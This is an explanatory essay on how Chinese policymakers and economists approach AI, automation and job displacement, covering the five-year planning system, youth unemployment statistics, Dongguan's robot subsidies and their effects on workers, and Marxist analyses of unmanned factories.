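# Chinese Economic Policy Thinking on AI, Automation and Job Displacement

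## How Chinese economic policy is made and how economists analyse automation

Chinese officials want artificial intelligence (AI) to raise productivity across the economy, and they have promised to treat jobs as a priority whenever they set economic policy, a commitment they call the employment-first strategy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched AI Plus, an initiative to spread AI through industry, consumption, public services and government. Five months later the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security (MOHRSS) announced that it was drafting a document on AI's impact on the job market, as Li reported in *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift* (2026). To judge the results, readers need to know how Chinese policy documents bind the people who receive them, what economists mean when they say that a machine displaces labour, and why Chinese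 job statistics need careful handling.

### From the Party's recommendations to a local programme

Every five years the Central Committee of the Communist Party adopts recommendations for the country's next five-year plan. It adopted the latest, *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025), on 23 October 2025. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, then expands the recommendations into a long outline on behalf of the State Council, and the National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, votes on it. The NPC voted on the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. According to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026), legislators at the same meeting passed a National Development Planning Law, which writes the customary procedure into law.

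Under Article 7 of the law, whose 38 articles Hubei Daily (2026) printed in full, the State Council compiles the plan on the basis of the Party's recommendations. This arrangement is old in substance. Li Hongzhong 李鸿忠 (2026), introducing the draft to the legislature in the speech *关于《中华人民共和国国家发展规划法（草案）》的说明*, presented it as codifying a practice that began in 1953 and has produced 14 plans. But the law now requires the government to base the plan on a Party document that has no legal force of its own. The legislature acts late in the process, and Stephen G., in *China on AI Job Loss*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, writes that it "generally rubber-stamps" what the Party leadership has already decided. The planning law's history mostly supports his view. Delegates' comments led to 17 changes, eight of them substantive by the legislature's count, but none of the main ones altered the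 order in which Party, cabinet and legislature act.

Only some of the targets in China's five-year plans are binding. China Policy's *5-year planning now demands nationwide coordination*, an analysis by a research consultancy, separates binding targets, for which officials are held strictly accountable, from indicative ones, which the government expects the market to meet. The 14th plan had 20 targets. The binding ones were mainly ecological, with a few on welfare, such as average years of schooling. The unemployment target is indicative. Li Qiang's *政府工作报告* (2026), the premier's annual work report, lists holding the urban unemployment rate at about 5.5% as an "expected" target for 2026, alongside economic growth of 4.5% to 5%.

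The plan is guidance for private companies. Harris (2026) argues in *Plenums and Plans in China* that China's mixed economy is becoming less amenable to prescriptive planning, and points out that India dropped its five-year plans in 2017 after a similar shift. The Chinese plan does direct public money, because under Article 27 central government funds go first to the major tasks, policies and projects it names. By Li Qiang's count the 15th plan has 109 major projects. Twenty-eight of them serve "new quality productive forces", the leadership's term for growth driven by technology and higher productivity instead of more labour and capital. Another 25 serve people's livelihood, under headings for culture, education, health, care of the old and the very young, and social services, with no separate heading for jobs.

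Special plans, which ministries write for single fields, rank below the national plan, as do regional plans and the land-use plans that fix what can go where. Article 24 requires all of them to follow the national plan. MOHRSS, for example, has its own five-year plan. Xinhua reported in *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026) that, under the plan, the ministry aims by 2030 to help 25 million unemployed urban workers into new jobs and to assist 6.5 million people who have particular difficulty finding work.

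State Council Opinions run alongside this ladder. They direct ministries and local governments but are not laws, so a dismissed worker cannot base a legal claim on one. Their force is administrative, so subordinates have to show their superiors that they have acted, and they usually do this by issuing more documents. The NDRC's annual plan report, *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况* (2026), lists the AI Plus Opinions together with implementing opinions for ten fields. Priorities do not always move down the ladder in order. The AI Plus Opinions came out seven months before the five-year plan that now covers the same subject.

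Provinces, cities and counties come last, and they do most of the spending and hiring. Under Article 36 a province must send its draft five-year plan to the NDRC, which checks that it fits the national one, and each lower level's plan must fit the one above it. In 2015 Xi Jinping warned officials against leaving plans hanging on the wall instead of carrying them out, and against raising the target at each level on the way down. Both warnings appear in *用中长期规划指导经济社会发展是我们党治国理政的一种重要方式* (Xi 2025), a collection of his remarks on planning. The NDRC's head, Zheng Shanjie, conceded in April 2025 that the plans' goals and the available policy tools often did not match.

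Under the new law, money and promotion will probably still determine which central priorities a city takes seriously, as they did before March 2026. Zhou Guangquan, a deputy director of the NPC committee that revised the law, thinks it will curb arbitrary local deviations, according to China Policy's *Two Sessions*. But Article 34 makes a locality's record on the plan an "important reference" in judging its officials, and Article 35 punishes abuse of power and neglect of duty, not missed targets.

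### Who advises, and what an adviser's article proves

Under Articles 13 and 14, the plan's drafters must consult experts on major questions, produce a written report of the experts' reasoning, and draw on universities, think tanks and industry associations. The best-known research body is the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), which is under the State Council. The NDRC has its own research academy. The Central Party School trains senior officials and publishes a newspaper, *Study Times*.

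People move between these institutions. China Policy profiles Dong Yu, now at a planning institute of Tsinghua University, who previously worked in the NDRC's planning department and in the office of the Party's top economic commission. It also profiles Huang Zhengxue, a researcher at an NDRC institute who has helped draft more than ten core documents of the Central Committee and the State Council. Huang writes that ministries must set two sets of goals because national plans run for five years and land-use plans for fifteen, a problem he has had to deal with in his own work.

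His articles are still not policy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whose model Stephen G. applies to AI and jobs, describes Chinese AI regulation as the product of real-world conditions, Party ideology, a "world of ideas" and the bureaucracies. Scholars and corporate lobbyists compete in the world of ideas, and many of their proposals never get beyond it. An adviser's article is good evidence that a view is permissible and that somebody with access holds it, but weak evidence that the State Council will act on it.

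If a phrase appears in an adviser's article before it appears in an official document, the adviser may have had some influence. If the document came first, the article shows only that the adviser keeps up with official documents. In November 2025 *Study Times* urged industry to adopt new technology through "human-machine collaboration" (人机协同), meaning the use of AI alongside workers instead of in their place. The phrase was already in the opening paragraph of the AI Plus Opinions, published that August. *Study Times* also called for adjusting the level of automation in manufacturing to keep employment stable. That goes much further, towards the state deciding how fast factories automate, and its appearance in a Party School newspaper means that officials can discuss the idea in print.

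Proposals by delegates to the "Two Sessions", the annual March meetings of the NPC and of a political advisory conference, are not binding and deserve less weight. In 2025 Liu Qingfeng, chief executive of the AI company iFLYTEK, proposed a special unemployment insurance for people who lose work to AI, with a grace period of six to twelve months before layoffs. Lü Guoquan of the All-China Federation of Trade Unions pointed to foreign practices that China might copy, including a rule against replacing more than 30% of the workers in a single position and an extra tax of 0.5% to 3% to fund unemployment benefits. These proposals are useful mainly for showing the interests of each side. Liu, an employer, would pay displaced workers out of insurance, while the union's approach would restrict or tax employers. Cai Fang, the labour economist who argues for steering AI towards jobs, has more standing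 than either man, but his articles are not policy either.

### Tasks, output and wages

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo gave the task model its best-known form in a series of papers from 2018 on. They treat production as a long list of tasks, such as welding a seam or checking an invoice. If a machine can do a task, the firm uses either labour or the machine, whichever is cheaper. Economists had long described new technology as making each worker more productive, which made it hard to see how a machine could hurt workers for long.

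In the simplest version every task takes an equal slice of total spending. Picture the tasks along a line of length one, running from N − 1 to N, with machines doing everything up to a point I and people doing the rest. Labour's share of income, s, is then just the length of the part that people do:

s = N − I

In the displacement effect, engineers learn to automate another task, so I moves up and s falls. In the new-task effect, new and more complex tasks appear at the top of the line, so N moves up, old tasks drop off the bottom, and s rises. The productivity effect, which the line does not show, occurs because automation lowers costs, output grows, and firms need more of everything, including the tasks that people still do. Chinese officials usually group the new-task and productivity effects together as job creation.

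Total wages are the number of workers L times the average wage w. They are also, by definition, labour's share s of total income Y. Setting the two equal and dividing by the wage gives

L = sY/w

Suppose output is 100, the wage is 1 and labour's share of output is 0.50, so the economy employs 50 people. If automation cuts labour's share to 0.45 and the wage does not change, producing the same output employs only 45. To restore employment to 50, output has to grow by 11.1%, to 50/0.45 = 111.1. If output grows by 10%, matching the 10% fall in labour's share, employment is 0.45 × 110 = 49.5, still 1% lower than before.

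Whether growth can make up for a fall in the share depends heavily on how fast the share falls. At 5% a year, the top of the official range for 2026, output takes a little over two years to grow by 11.1%. Ordinary growth easily makes up for a fall spread over a decade, but no realistic growth rate could make up for the same fall within a year. If new tasks bring the share back up to 0.47, output needs to grow by only 6.4%.

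The example's assumption of a constant wage is optimistic. The premier's targets for 2026 also have household income growing in step with the economy. If wages per worker keep pace with output, Y/w stays constant and employment falls in proportion to s, by 10% in this case, however fast the economy grows. (Household income includes pensions and rents, so the official target is not quite a wage target.) A promise of more jobs and better pay together therefore depends on s, and so on the kind of machines firms buy. The bad case is what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" technology, a machine barely cheaper than the worker it replaces, which displaces as many people as a much more productive one but adds almost nothing to output. "Employment-friendly development", the official aim of growth in which technical progress also sustains jobs, in these terms means keeping s up while Y grows.

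The formula is true by definition, so it does not show why s changed. Labour's share can fall for reasons unrelated to automation, such as a shift of spending towards industries that employ few people. The formula also treats all workers as alike, so a welder losing a job in one province and a data engineer being hired in another cancel out.

### What the job figures count

The headline figures show no collapse in employment. Surveyed urban unemployment averaged 5.2% in 2025, and the government counted 12.67 million new urban jobs that year. Its target for 2026 is more than 12 million. Xinhua reports that unemployment also averaged 5.2% in the first ten months of 2026 and was 5.1% in October.

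Unemployment is much higher among young people. In October 2026 the rate was 17.2% for people aged 16 to 24, 7.3% for those aged 25 to 29 and 3.9% for those aged 30 to 59, according to 钛媒体's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026), a bulletin from the technology news site TMTPost. The youth rate rises and falls with the academic calendar. It was 15.6% in May 2026, as China Daily's *Pro-hiring policies yield jobs* (2026) reported. By August, after the year's graduates had arrived, it was 18.9%, and it eased to 18.0% in September, according to Haberler's *Çin'de 16-24 yaş grubunda genç işsizlik oranı eylülde yüzde 18'e geriledi* (2026), a Turkish report of the official data. A record 12.2 million people graduated in 2025, as The Star's *China's jobless rate for young people eases to 16.9%* (2025) reported, and 12.7 million in 2026, though that figure rests on CGKhabar's *चीन में युवा बेरोजगारी की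 दर घटी* (2026), from a small Indian news site.

These youth unemployment figures are not comparable with those from before 2023. In the middle of that year the rate reached 21.3%, and the National Bureau of Statistics stopped publishing it. Some months later the bureau introduced a measure that excludes students. There is a case for the change, since a student looking for a few hours of paid work is not in the same position as a graduate with no income. But the new measure also excludes people who stay on for another degree because they see no job prospects. The 18.9% recorded in August 2025 and August 2026 is the highest rate on the new definition, but comparing it with the old 21.3% gives little indication of whether conditions are better or worse.

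The official count of new urban jobs is easy to mistake for net job growth. It covers people who found urban work during the year, minus those who retired or died, but does not subtract those who lost a job. In 2022 the count was 12.06 million, while the number of people working in towns and cities fell by about 8.4 million.

The urban survey may also miss job losses among rural migrants. It does include those who live in cities, and 财联社's *国家统计局：就业形势总体稳定，城镇调查失业率下降* (2026), a report from the financial newswire Cailianshe, puts the October unemployment rate for workers with rural registration elsewhere at 4.8%, below the 5.2% for locally registered workers. The lower rate could mean that migrants are doing better in the job market, but it would also appear if migrants who lose a city job return to their village, where the urban survey doesn't cover them and a little farm work counts as employment.

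Gig work also hides job losses from the unemployment rate. An hour of paid work in the survey week is enough to count as employed, so a laid-off machinist who starts delivering meals does not appear as unemployed. Stephen G. puts the number of gig workers at 200 million, and by the ministry's figures a pilot injury insurance scheme covers 25.1 million of them. Such a move shows up in pay, hours and insurance, if anywhere, and the average working week in Chinese firms is already 48.3 hours. TrendForce's *China's Q3 Urban Surveyed Unemployment Rate Rises to 5.2%* cites a press report that a Tsinghua team puts "broad" unemployment, including the long-term unemployed, at up to 10.2%. That estimate is third-hand and comes without its method, so it gives a reason to distrust the surveyed rate of 5.2% but cannot replace it.

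Officials explain the gap in unemployment between young and old mainly as a structural employment problem, a mismatch between people's skills and the jobs on offer. In response, the government subsidised 11 million training places in 2025, and universities have been instructed to adjust the subjects they teach. The unemployment rates by age are consistent with this explanation, but also with weak demand or automation. When demand is weak, firms stop hiring before they lay people off, so the people who suffer are those who do not yet have a job. The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, as translated by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform, describes demand as sluggish. Automating the simple tasks that firms used to give beginners would produce much the same pattern. Unemployment rates by age cannot separate these causes, which would require comparing vacancies by occupation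 with the skills of jobseekers. Training fixes a mismatch, but it does little for graduates who cannot find work because orders are down or because machines now do entry-level jobs.

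## Robots in Guangdong's factories and the shrinking workforce

A decade ago, officials in southern China worried more about a shortage of factory workers than about jobless graduates. Dongguan, a city in Guangdong province with more than 80,000 manufacturers, made a fifth of the world's smartphones and a tenth of its shoes. Migrants from poorer provinces did most of the work, and factory owners complained that too few were coming. In August 2014 the city government offered to pay part of the cost of replacing workers with machines. It called the policy "machines replace people" (机器换人), a name that other Chinese cities also used.

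Subsidising the removal of jobs is hard to reconcile with a promise to put employment first. Officials argued that China was running short of workers, so robots would fill gaps rather than take anyone's place. There is now fairly good evidence on what happened to the workers, so this claim can be tested.

### What the city paid for

The Dongguan government's *东莞市推进企业“机器换人”行动计划（2014－2016 年）* (2014), an action plan running to 2016, lists cutting staff as the first of its four aims, ahead of efficiency, quality and safety. It calls for 1,000 to 1,500 automation projects, technical upgrading at more than half of the city's larger industrial firms, and output of at least 110,000 yuan per worker at those firms, up from 80,000 in 2013. To meet that productivity target without cutting jobs, the firms would have had to increase output by 37.5%, or about 11% a year for three years, when China's economy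 was growing at about 7%. If they hit the target, the city's larger factories would very probably employ fewer people.

Firms that bought machines with their own cash, a loan or a lease could afterwards claim back part of the cost or interest, and importers of equipment could claim 2% of its value, up to 1 million yuan a year. Town governments had to report their projects, and the city took the results into account when it judged their record on industrial investment. *Factories turn to robots amid labor woes*, from the Shanghai news site Shine, puts the fund at 600 million yuan over three years and the top subsidy rate at 15%. Later budgets were bigger, and Zhou's *Could robotic automation replace China's 100 million workers in its manufacturing industry?* reports 385 million yuan for a single year. The action plan provides for training technicians and for courses to persuade managers that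 automation pays, but it has no measures for workers whose jobs disappear.

China Daily's *Dongguan emerges robotics trailblazer* (2016) describes a workshop at Everwin Precision Technology where 650 people had polished phone cases along ten conveyor belts. A year later, 60 robot arms did the polishing and 30 people supervised them. By then more than 1,000 manufacturers in Dongguan had automated, and an official economist expected their workforce to shrink by more than 71,000. According to Xinhua's *The world's factory replaces men with machines* (2017), by January 2017 the city had funded nearly 2,700 projects that brought in 76,000 machines and "freed" 200,000 line workers, or about 74 workers per project and 2.6 per machine.

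Both counts are official, but they come from firms applying for money meant to reduce staff, which gave them a reason to overstate the numbers. Factory visits make the scale believable, though. Huang Yu, who began fieldwork in Dongguan in 2015, reports in Made in China Journal's *Robot Threat or Robot Dividend?* that production-line staffing at four firms fell by 67% to 85% after automation. Workers cut from a line are not always dismissed. Sharif and Huang's *Upgrading the Workshop of the World* describes a factory that went from 20 workers per line to three and moved the displaced workers to quality control.

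The province's headline figure is much less reliable. In March 2015 Xinhua (2015) reported that Guangdong would invest 943 billion yuan within three years to replace workers with robots at 1,950 companies. The average industrial robot cost under 100,000 yuan that year, according to customs data. At that price, 943 billion yuan would have bought more than nine million robots, while all of China bought 87,000 in 2016. Guangdong's 2014 opinion on technical upgrading probably explains the figure. In it, the provincial government hoped for over 900 billion yuan of industrial investment of every kind, from new equipment to greener production, with firms in the lead. The 943 billion was therefore almost certainly total upgrading investment, mostly the companies' own money, rather than a robot subsidy.

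### The link to Made in China 2025

Dongguan's action plan came nine months before *Made in China 2025*, the national plan that often gets the credit for the city's programme. The State Council published *Made in China 2025*, a ten-year strategy for upgrading manufacturing, in May 2015. The strategy describes Chinese manufacturing as large but not strong, and aims to lead the world by the centenary of the People's Republic in 2049. An LSE blog article on robot adoption gives the goals for 2020 as producing 100,000 industrial robots a year and having 150 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, three times the density reported for 2015.

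Local officials then fitted what they were already doing to the national strategy. By February 2017 Dongguan had its own "Dongguan Manufacturing 2025", and a city plan issued that month explicitly tied smart manufacturing to the national version. The Guangdong Economic and Information Commission's *广东省工业企业技术改造三年行动计划（2018-2020 年）* (2018) set a target of 25,000 firms and 2 trillion yuan of upgrading investment. In Jiangsu province, a 2015 policy on the Liyang government's website called for 100 "machines replace people" demonstration projects and 1,000 more robots by 2017. By 2020 China accounted for 44% of the world's new robot installations, according to a University of Melbourne report.

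The subsidies have outlasted the original plan. In 2022, the Dongguan Bureau of Industry and Information Technology called for applications from specialised smaller firms in *关于开展2023年东莞市工业和信息化专项资金“专精特新”企业技改项目入库工作的通知*. It offered up to 20% of a project's cost and repeated the four aims of 2014, with fewer staff still first. A more recent Dongguan call combines central and city money for upgrading that includes robots and AI. Dongguan Today's *Dongguan invests big in AI and industrial upgrades* describes a leading policy document centred on AI in manufacturing, with targets for 2027.

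### Why scarcity made robots look harmless

The Dongguan plan opens with the idea that a technology dividend should replace the demographic dividend, which is the growth a country gains while the working-age share of its population is rising. Output per person equals output per worker multiplied by the share of people who work, so a rising share lifts living standards even if output per worker stays the same. The South China Morning Post puts China's workforce at 58% of the population in 1979 and about 74% in 2010. That rise alone would have raised output per person by 28%, or about 0.8% a year for three decades.

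The working-age population fell by 3.45 million in 2012, the first drop in modern Chinese history according to Shine, and by 4.87 million in 2015. Ma Jiantang, a former head of the National Bureau of Statistics, expected the decline to continue until 2030.

The second idea comes from the economist W. Arthur Lewis, who in 1954 described a poor country with more people on its farms than the farms need. When one of them leaves for a factory, the harvest hardly changes, so factories can keep hiring at a wage not far above what a farm family lives on. Owners reinvest the profits and hire more. Eventually the surplus workers run out, each further departure reduces farm output, and employers have to raise wages to recruit. Economists call this the Lewis turning point. The labour economist Cai Fang was among the first to argue that China was reaching it, and wages on the coast fitted his account.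 According to Xinhua, Dongguan's minimum wage rose from 690 yuan a month in 2006 to 1,510 in 2015.

Together the two ideas make a case for robots. The working-age population shrinks each year, and the villages have no surplus workers left to send. Coastal factories compete for workers, wages rise faster than productivity, and foreign buyers move their orders to cheaper countries. A robot that does the work of three people then keeps the factory open and saves its other jobs. On this view the robot displaces no one, because the factory could not have filled those three jobs.

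China's supply of migrant workers was still growing in the mid-2010s. Fulco (2016), in *China, the World's Automated Factory*, counts 277 million in 2015, and Huang gives 282 million for 2016. Shine reports, however, that many migrants were leaving hard jobs on the coast for work nearer home, and that those who stayed wanted higher pay. Guangdong was therefore short of workers at the wages it paid, but this did not mean that China was short of workers. Employers normally end such a shortage by raising wages, while Guangdong's government froze the minimum wage from 2015 to 2017.

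### How quickly a robot paid for itself

Without considering demography, a factory owner can estimate how quickly machines will pay for themselves by dividing their cost, less any subsidy, by the wages they save each year. The helmet maker that Sharif and Huang visited spent 4.5 million yuan on automation and went from 93 workers to 36. Fulco gives the average migrant wage as 3,072 yuan a month, or 36,864 a year. At that wage, employing 57 fewer workers saved 2.1 million yuan a year, and the investment paid for itself in 2.1 years. With a 15% subsidy, the firm would have spent 3.83 million yuan and recovered it in 1.8 years, about four months sooner.

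At the customs price of 100,000 yuan, taken as an upper limit, a robot that replaces one worker pays for itself in 2.7 years, or 2.3 with the subsidy. If it replaces 2.6 workers, the average in Xinhua's figures, the time drops to about one year. The calculation leaves out installation, tooling and programming, which would lengthen the payback time, and the employer's social insurance contributions, which would shorten it.

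Dongguan officials promised that a batch of projects costing 4.2 billion yuan and removing more than 30,000 jobs would pay for themselves in two years, according to Shine. The cost is up to 140,000 yuan per job. To recover that in two years, a firm has to gain 70,000 yuan a year from each post it cuts, nearly twice the average migrant wage. Wages in Dongguan were above average, and firms also gained from fewer defects and higher output, but the two-year estimate still looks optimistic.

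The subsidy matters much less in these sums than the wage and the price of the machine. Robohub's *What's propelling China's industrial robot revolution?* (2015) cites analysts who put the payback period at 11.8 years in 2008 and 1.7 years in 2015, a fall too large for a 15% grant to explain. Sharif and Huang's *Industrial Automation in China's "Workshop of the World"* (2019), which draws on interviews with officials, managers and workers, concludes that subsidies played only a minor role in firms' decisions. The LSE article, which uses data on individual firms, gives policy somewhat more weight and finds signs that both labour conditions and government support mattered. If Sharif and Huang are right, the city mostly paid for automation that firms would have carried out anyway, and the effect on workers would have been much the same without the programme.

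### What happened to the workers

The best evidence on that effect comes from tracking people instead of factories. Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, used a national household survey to follow 7,098 people who were in waged work outside farming in 2010, every two years until 2016. The survey does not record who worked near a robot, so they estimated each city's exposure. They multiplied the number of robots per thousand workers in each industry nationwide by that industry's share of the city's jobs in 2000, then added up the results. If electronics had ten robots per thousand workers nationwide and employed 30% of a city's workforce, it added three to that city's exposure score.

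This matters for the scarcity argument because Chinese industries may have bought robots when they could not find workers. Robot adoption and employment would then be correlated for reasons other than the robots' effect on jobs. Giuntella and colleagues therefore used only the part of Chinese robot adoption that they could predict from robot adoption in the same industries in nine European countries, since a labor shortage in Dongguan would not lead German or Swedish factories to automate.

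Where exposure to robots was one standard deviation higher, workers were 5.4 percentage points less likely to have a job, against an average employment rate of 81%, and 4.3 points more likely to be unemployed. People who stayed in work earned 7.8% less per hour but worked 8% longer, so their annual earnings showed no clear change. Employment fell by 7.2 points among people with a middle-school education or less, but did not measurably fall among those with at least three years of college. It fell by 6.9 points among people aged 45 to 59 and by 3.7 points among those aged 16 to 24. Exposed workers also took more technical training, mainly the younger ones, while older ones retired earlier.

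The employment results are more robust than the pay results. They hold after controlling for trade and foreign investment, and when the exposure measure excludes the electronics industry, which matters most for the estimates and for Dongguan. The pay figures are self-reported, come from 3,874 people and end in 2014. Comparing only the first and last years for people who stayed in the same city gives a larger loss of employment, 10.1 points, but a smaller cut in hourly pay, 3.4%. These numbers cannot be converted into a national total of jobs lost because the method compares cities with each other, so any gain that all cities share, such as cheaper goods, cancels out.

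Surveys of firms are more reassuring. Stanford King Center's *Robot Inc* reports that Chinese manufacturers with higher labour costs and more workers quitting are more likely to use robots, but that they do not replace current workers with them. It also finds that robots mostly do manual, dirty or dangerous work. In Dongguan, only about 20% of the firms that had automated laid anyone off, according to a survey reported by China Daily (2016), and the city had 1.2 job offers for every job seeker.

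Both findings can be right. A factory that loses a large part of its workforce every year can shrink by not replacing the people who leave, and its manager can truthfully report no layoffs. If nearby factories have also stopped hiring, workers who left expecting to find similar work appear in the household survey as unemployed. Zhou interviewed Xia Xiaobo, 34, who quit a Dongguan electronics factory because he feared automation would ruin his prospects, and then spent the equivalent of three months' pay on a course in automation programming. Zhou calls him displaced, but he would not appear in any count of layoffs.

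The household survey deserves more weight in judging how robots affected workers because it follows people after they leave the factory. Its results do not support the idea that robots only filled vacancies, since employment would then have held steady among people who already had jobs in 2010.

### Scarce workers and jobless graduates

Estimates differ on whether machines in Dongguan replaced more workers than its factories lacked. China Daily reported a shortage of 200,000 workers, which roughly matches the 200,000 posts that machines had replaced by early 2017. Huang cites a 2015 shortage estimate of 100,000 and a figure of 190,000 posts removed, which would mean that the programme cut almost twice as many jobs as factories had trouble filling. Neither shortage figure comes with an explanation of how it was calculated. Even if the numbers matched exactly, the workers who lost their jobs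 may not have been the kind that factories lacked.

Older, less educated workers lost the most in the survey by Giuntella and colleagues, while factories were short of technicians and of young people willing to do dull work for the going wage. A 50-year-old who had spent twenty years on an assembly line gained little from either shortage. Xinhua reported that the general manager of Ensheng, a Dongguan mould maker, blamed the limited skills of former farmers for holding the company back and hired seven technical college graduates to run machines worth over 1.5 million yuan each. In 2016 the central government projected that China would lack 4.5 million people skilled in robotics and computer-controlled tools by 2025, but most students at a private robotics school Huang visited in Dongguan already knew electrical work or machine maintenance. The basic course cost 6,000 yuan, about two months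 of the average migrant's pay.

The shortage of factory workers does little to help graduates, because the vacancies are not graduate jobs. Youth unemployment is high even though the workforce has been shrinking since 2012. Robots are a poor explanation for graduates' difficulties, since Giuntella and colleagues found no clear loss of employment among the college-educated. Their data end in 2016, however, and later digital tools may have different effects. Cheng's *Digital Transformation and the Restructuring of Employment* (2025) finds that listed firms that digitalised up to 2023 hired fewer manual and auxiliary workers but more professionals.

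Some young workers do end up in factories, on worse terms than their parents had. The economist Zhang Dandan told a 2024 forum, summarised in Peking University's *AI's Potential Impact on China's Labor Market* (2024), that manufacturers increasingly prefer short-term jobs to formal ones because digital equipment has lowered the skills required, export orders vary with the seasons, and legal protections have made formal employees more expensive. These temporary workers tend to be young and relatively well educated, and she thinks official statistics undercount them. If she is right, the automation meant to make up for a shortage of workers has also made it easier for factories to hire people for only a few months at a time.

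## The unmanned factory in Marxist economics

The Dongguan phone-case workshop kept 30 people to supervise its robot arms. If those 30 had left too, the factory would still have made and sold goods and earned a return on its machines, and most economists would have seen nothing odd in that. A Marxist economist has to explain where the profit comes from, because in Marx's theory only human labour creates new value. Chinese students learn this theory at university, and much of the economic vocabulary in Party documents comes from it, so scholars have written a good deal about the unmanned factory in Chinese journals.

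### The terms and a worked example

Productive forces are the workers, tools and knowledge with which a society produces things. Relations of production are the social arrangements under which it does so, meaning who owns the factories, who works for whom, and how they divide the product. Miao Yijing (2026), in *跨越“恩格斯停顿”的历史唯物主义解答*, treats ownership as the foundation, because it largely settles who gains from a new machine. In Marx's view of history, the productive forces keep advancing and the relations of production have to catch up. When officials count AI among the "new quality productive forces", they therefore imply that any trouble it causes is a problem with the relations of production.

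Marx split a firm's capital in two. Constant capital, c, pays for machines, buildings and materials, which pass their own value on to the product and add nothing more. A robot that costs 100,000 yuan and polishes a million phone cases before it wears out adds 0.1 yuan to each case. Variable capital, v, pays wages. Workers add more value than their wages cost, and the difference is surplus value, which Chinese textbooks write as m, after the German *Mehrwert*. The rate of surplus value is m/v. The organic composition of capital is c/v, which rises when a firm replaces people with machines. The profit rate compares surplus value with everything the owner has laid out:

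p = m/(c + v)

A firm with constant capital of 50, wages of 50 and a rate of surplus value of 100% produces surplus value of 50, so its profit rate is 50/100, or 50%. Suppose it automates and spends the same 100 as 80 on machines and materials and 20 on wages. At the same rate of surplus value, surplus value falls to 20 and the profit rate to 20%, while the organic composition rises from 1 to 4. To restore the 50% profit rate, the owner would need surplus value of 50 from wages of 20, a rate of 250%. With no wage bill, the profit rate would be zero.

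Marx concluded that mechanisation tends to undermine profit in the long run, but his conclusion depends heavily on the fixed 100% rate of surplus value. If workers always keep half of the value they add, their pay buys more as goods get cheaper, so real wages in the example keep up with productivity. The Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved in 1961 that if real wages stay constant, a technique that cuts costs for the firm adopting it cannot lower the general profit rate. In the pure case, then, automation cannot both lower the profit rate and leave real wages stagnant.

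### Where an unmanned factory's profit comes from

Yu Tianyu (2025) gives the orthodox answer in *人工智能挑战背景下马克思劳动价值论时代化审思*, published in *Marxism Studies* (马克思主义研究). Yu argues that AI is the product of work that engineers and others have already done, so it is constant capital and passes on only the value they put into it. Wang Shuixing (2021) made the same argument in the same journal, in *人工智能的马克思劳动价值论审思*, and added that to concede that AI can replace human labour completely is to deny the labour theory of value, and with it the foundations of classical Marxism. That is a reason to discount the consensus a little, since its defenders were committed to the conclusion before they considered AI.

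Yu uses the third volume of *Capital* to explain how an unmanned factory can still make a profit. Capital moves towards high profits until firms everywhere earn roughly the same rate. Each firm therefore receives a share of the whole economy's surplus value in proportion to its capital, whichever firm's workers produced it. Suppose one firm has 100 of constant capital and no workers, and another has 50 of constant and 50 of variable capital, as in the earlier example. Together they have 200 of capital and 50 of surplus value, so each earns 25, and the unmanned firm's 25 comes from the other firm's workers. With nine unmanned firms and one that employs workers, the same 50 is spread over 1,000 of capital and every firm earns 5%. Once no firm employs workers, there is no surplus value to share, and Yu expects capitalist production to collapse.

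This is consistent, but it makes the dispute very hard to settle with evidence. The unmanned firm's accounts would show an ordinary return on capital whether its machines created value or drew it from elsewhere. Economists could distinguish the two cases only by the profit rate of the whole economy, which also depends on monopoly, wages and demand.

Other writers doubt that the factory is really unmanned. Marx used the term "collective worker" for workers who each do part of the work on a product that none of them makes alone. Zhao Min and Wang Jinqiu (2020), in *资本主义智能化生产的马克思主义政治经济学分析*, also in *Marxism Studies*, argue that an empty factory floor still depends on human work. A "virtual workshop", a software copy of the plant, runs the floor. People program the copy, interpret its data and repair the machines when they fail, and their employers divide this work into narrow jobs much as factories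 used to. Zhao and Wang trace the supply chain as far as Congolese miners, who dig minerals for electronics by hand for one to three dollars a day. Cheng Meng (2026), in *劳动力商品化与智能时代的“知识价值论”批判*, published by a Wuhan University journal, also counts knowledge workers as part of the collective worker.

If they are right, the 80/20 example overstates the loss of surplus value for the economy as a whole. Part of the 80 goes to suppliers of software and maintenance, who spend some of it on wages, and their workers produce surplus value too.

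Neither argument explains why firms that shed workers often become more profitable. *人工智能时代"活劳动"减少与价值量增加矛盾吗?*, a 2024 article, attributes this to uneven productivity and treats it as temporary. A numerical example shows Marx's mechanism. Suppose a firm using the old method spends 100 to make 100 phone cases worth 150, or 1.5 each, for a profit of 50%. The first firm to automate spends 80 on machines and materials and 20 on wages, and makes 120 cases. Surplus value of 20 brings their total value to 120, or 1 each. Most cases still come from old factories, so the price stays at 1.5, and the firm takes in 180 on an outlay of 100, a profit of 80%. Once its rivals have bought the same machines, the price falls to 1 and the profit rate to 20%. A firm that kept the old method would earn nothing, since its 100 cases would sell for the 100 it spent. Owners therefore have good reason to automate even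 though they all end up with a lower profit rate.

These explanations are compatible, and Yu uses elements of all of them. The main dissent comes from Wang Tian'en and Jiao Chenghuan (2025), in *劳动价值论发展的人工智能前沿*, published in East China Normal University's journal. They argue that AI can create value because, with general AI, people are building creativity into a machine. If so, the most advanced machines are no longer constant capital, and the arithmetic above fails for them.

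### The Engels' pause

There is much less disagreement about what is to blame. Yu quotes Marx's remark that the conflicts around machinery arise from its capitalist use, not from the machine itself. Liu Haijun (2021), in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论* (*Marxism Studies*), concludes that only replacing private ownership with public ownership can resolve the harms of AI.

Wang Song, an economics lecturer at the Central Party School, offered a milder version at a seminar held by a studio of the state-run China News Service on 22 October 2026. He discussed the "Engels' pause", the decades of British industrialisation when output rose while real wages stagnated. According to 东方财富网's *AI时代别让“恩格斯停顿”重演* (2026), he called the pause a passing feature of every industrial revolution and traced it to the relations of production that form around a technology. He said that rich countries escaped it through collective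 wage bargaining, a widening division of labour that created jobs, and unequal exchange with poorer countries, and that digital technology is now changing those conditions.

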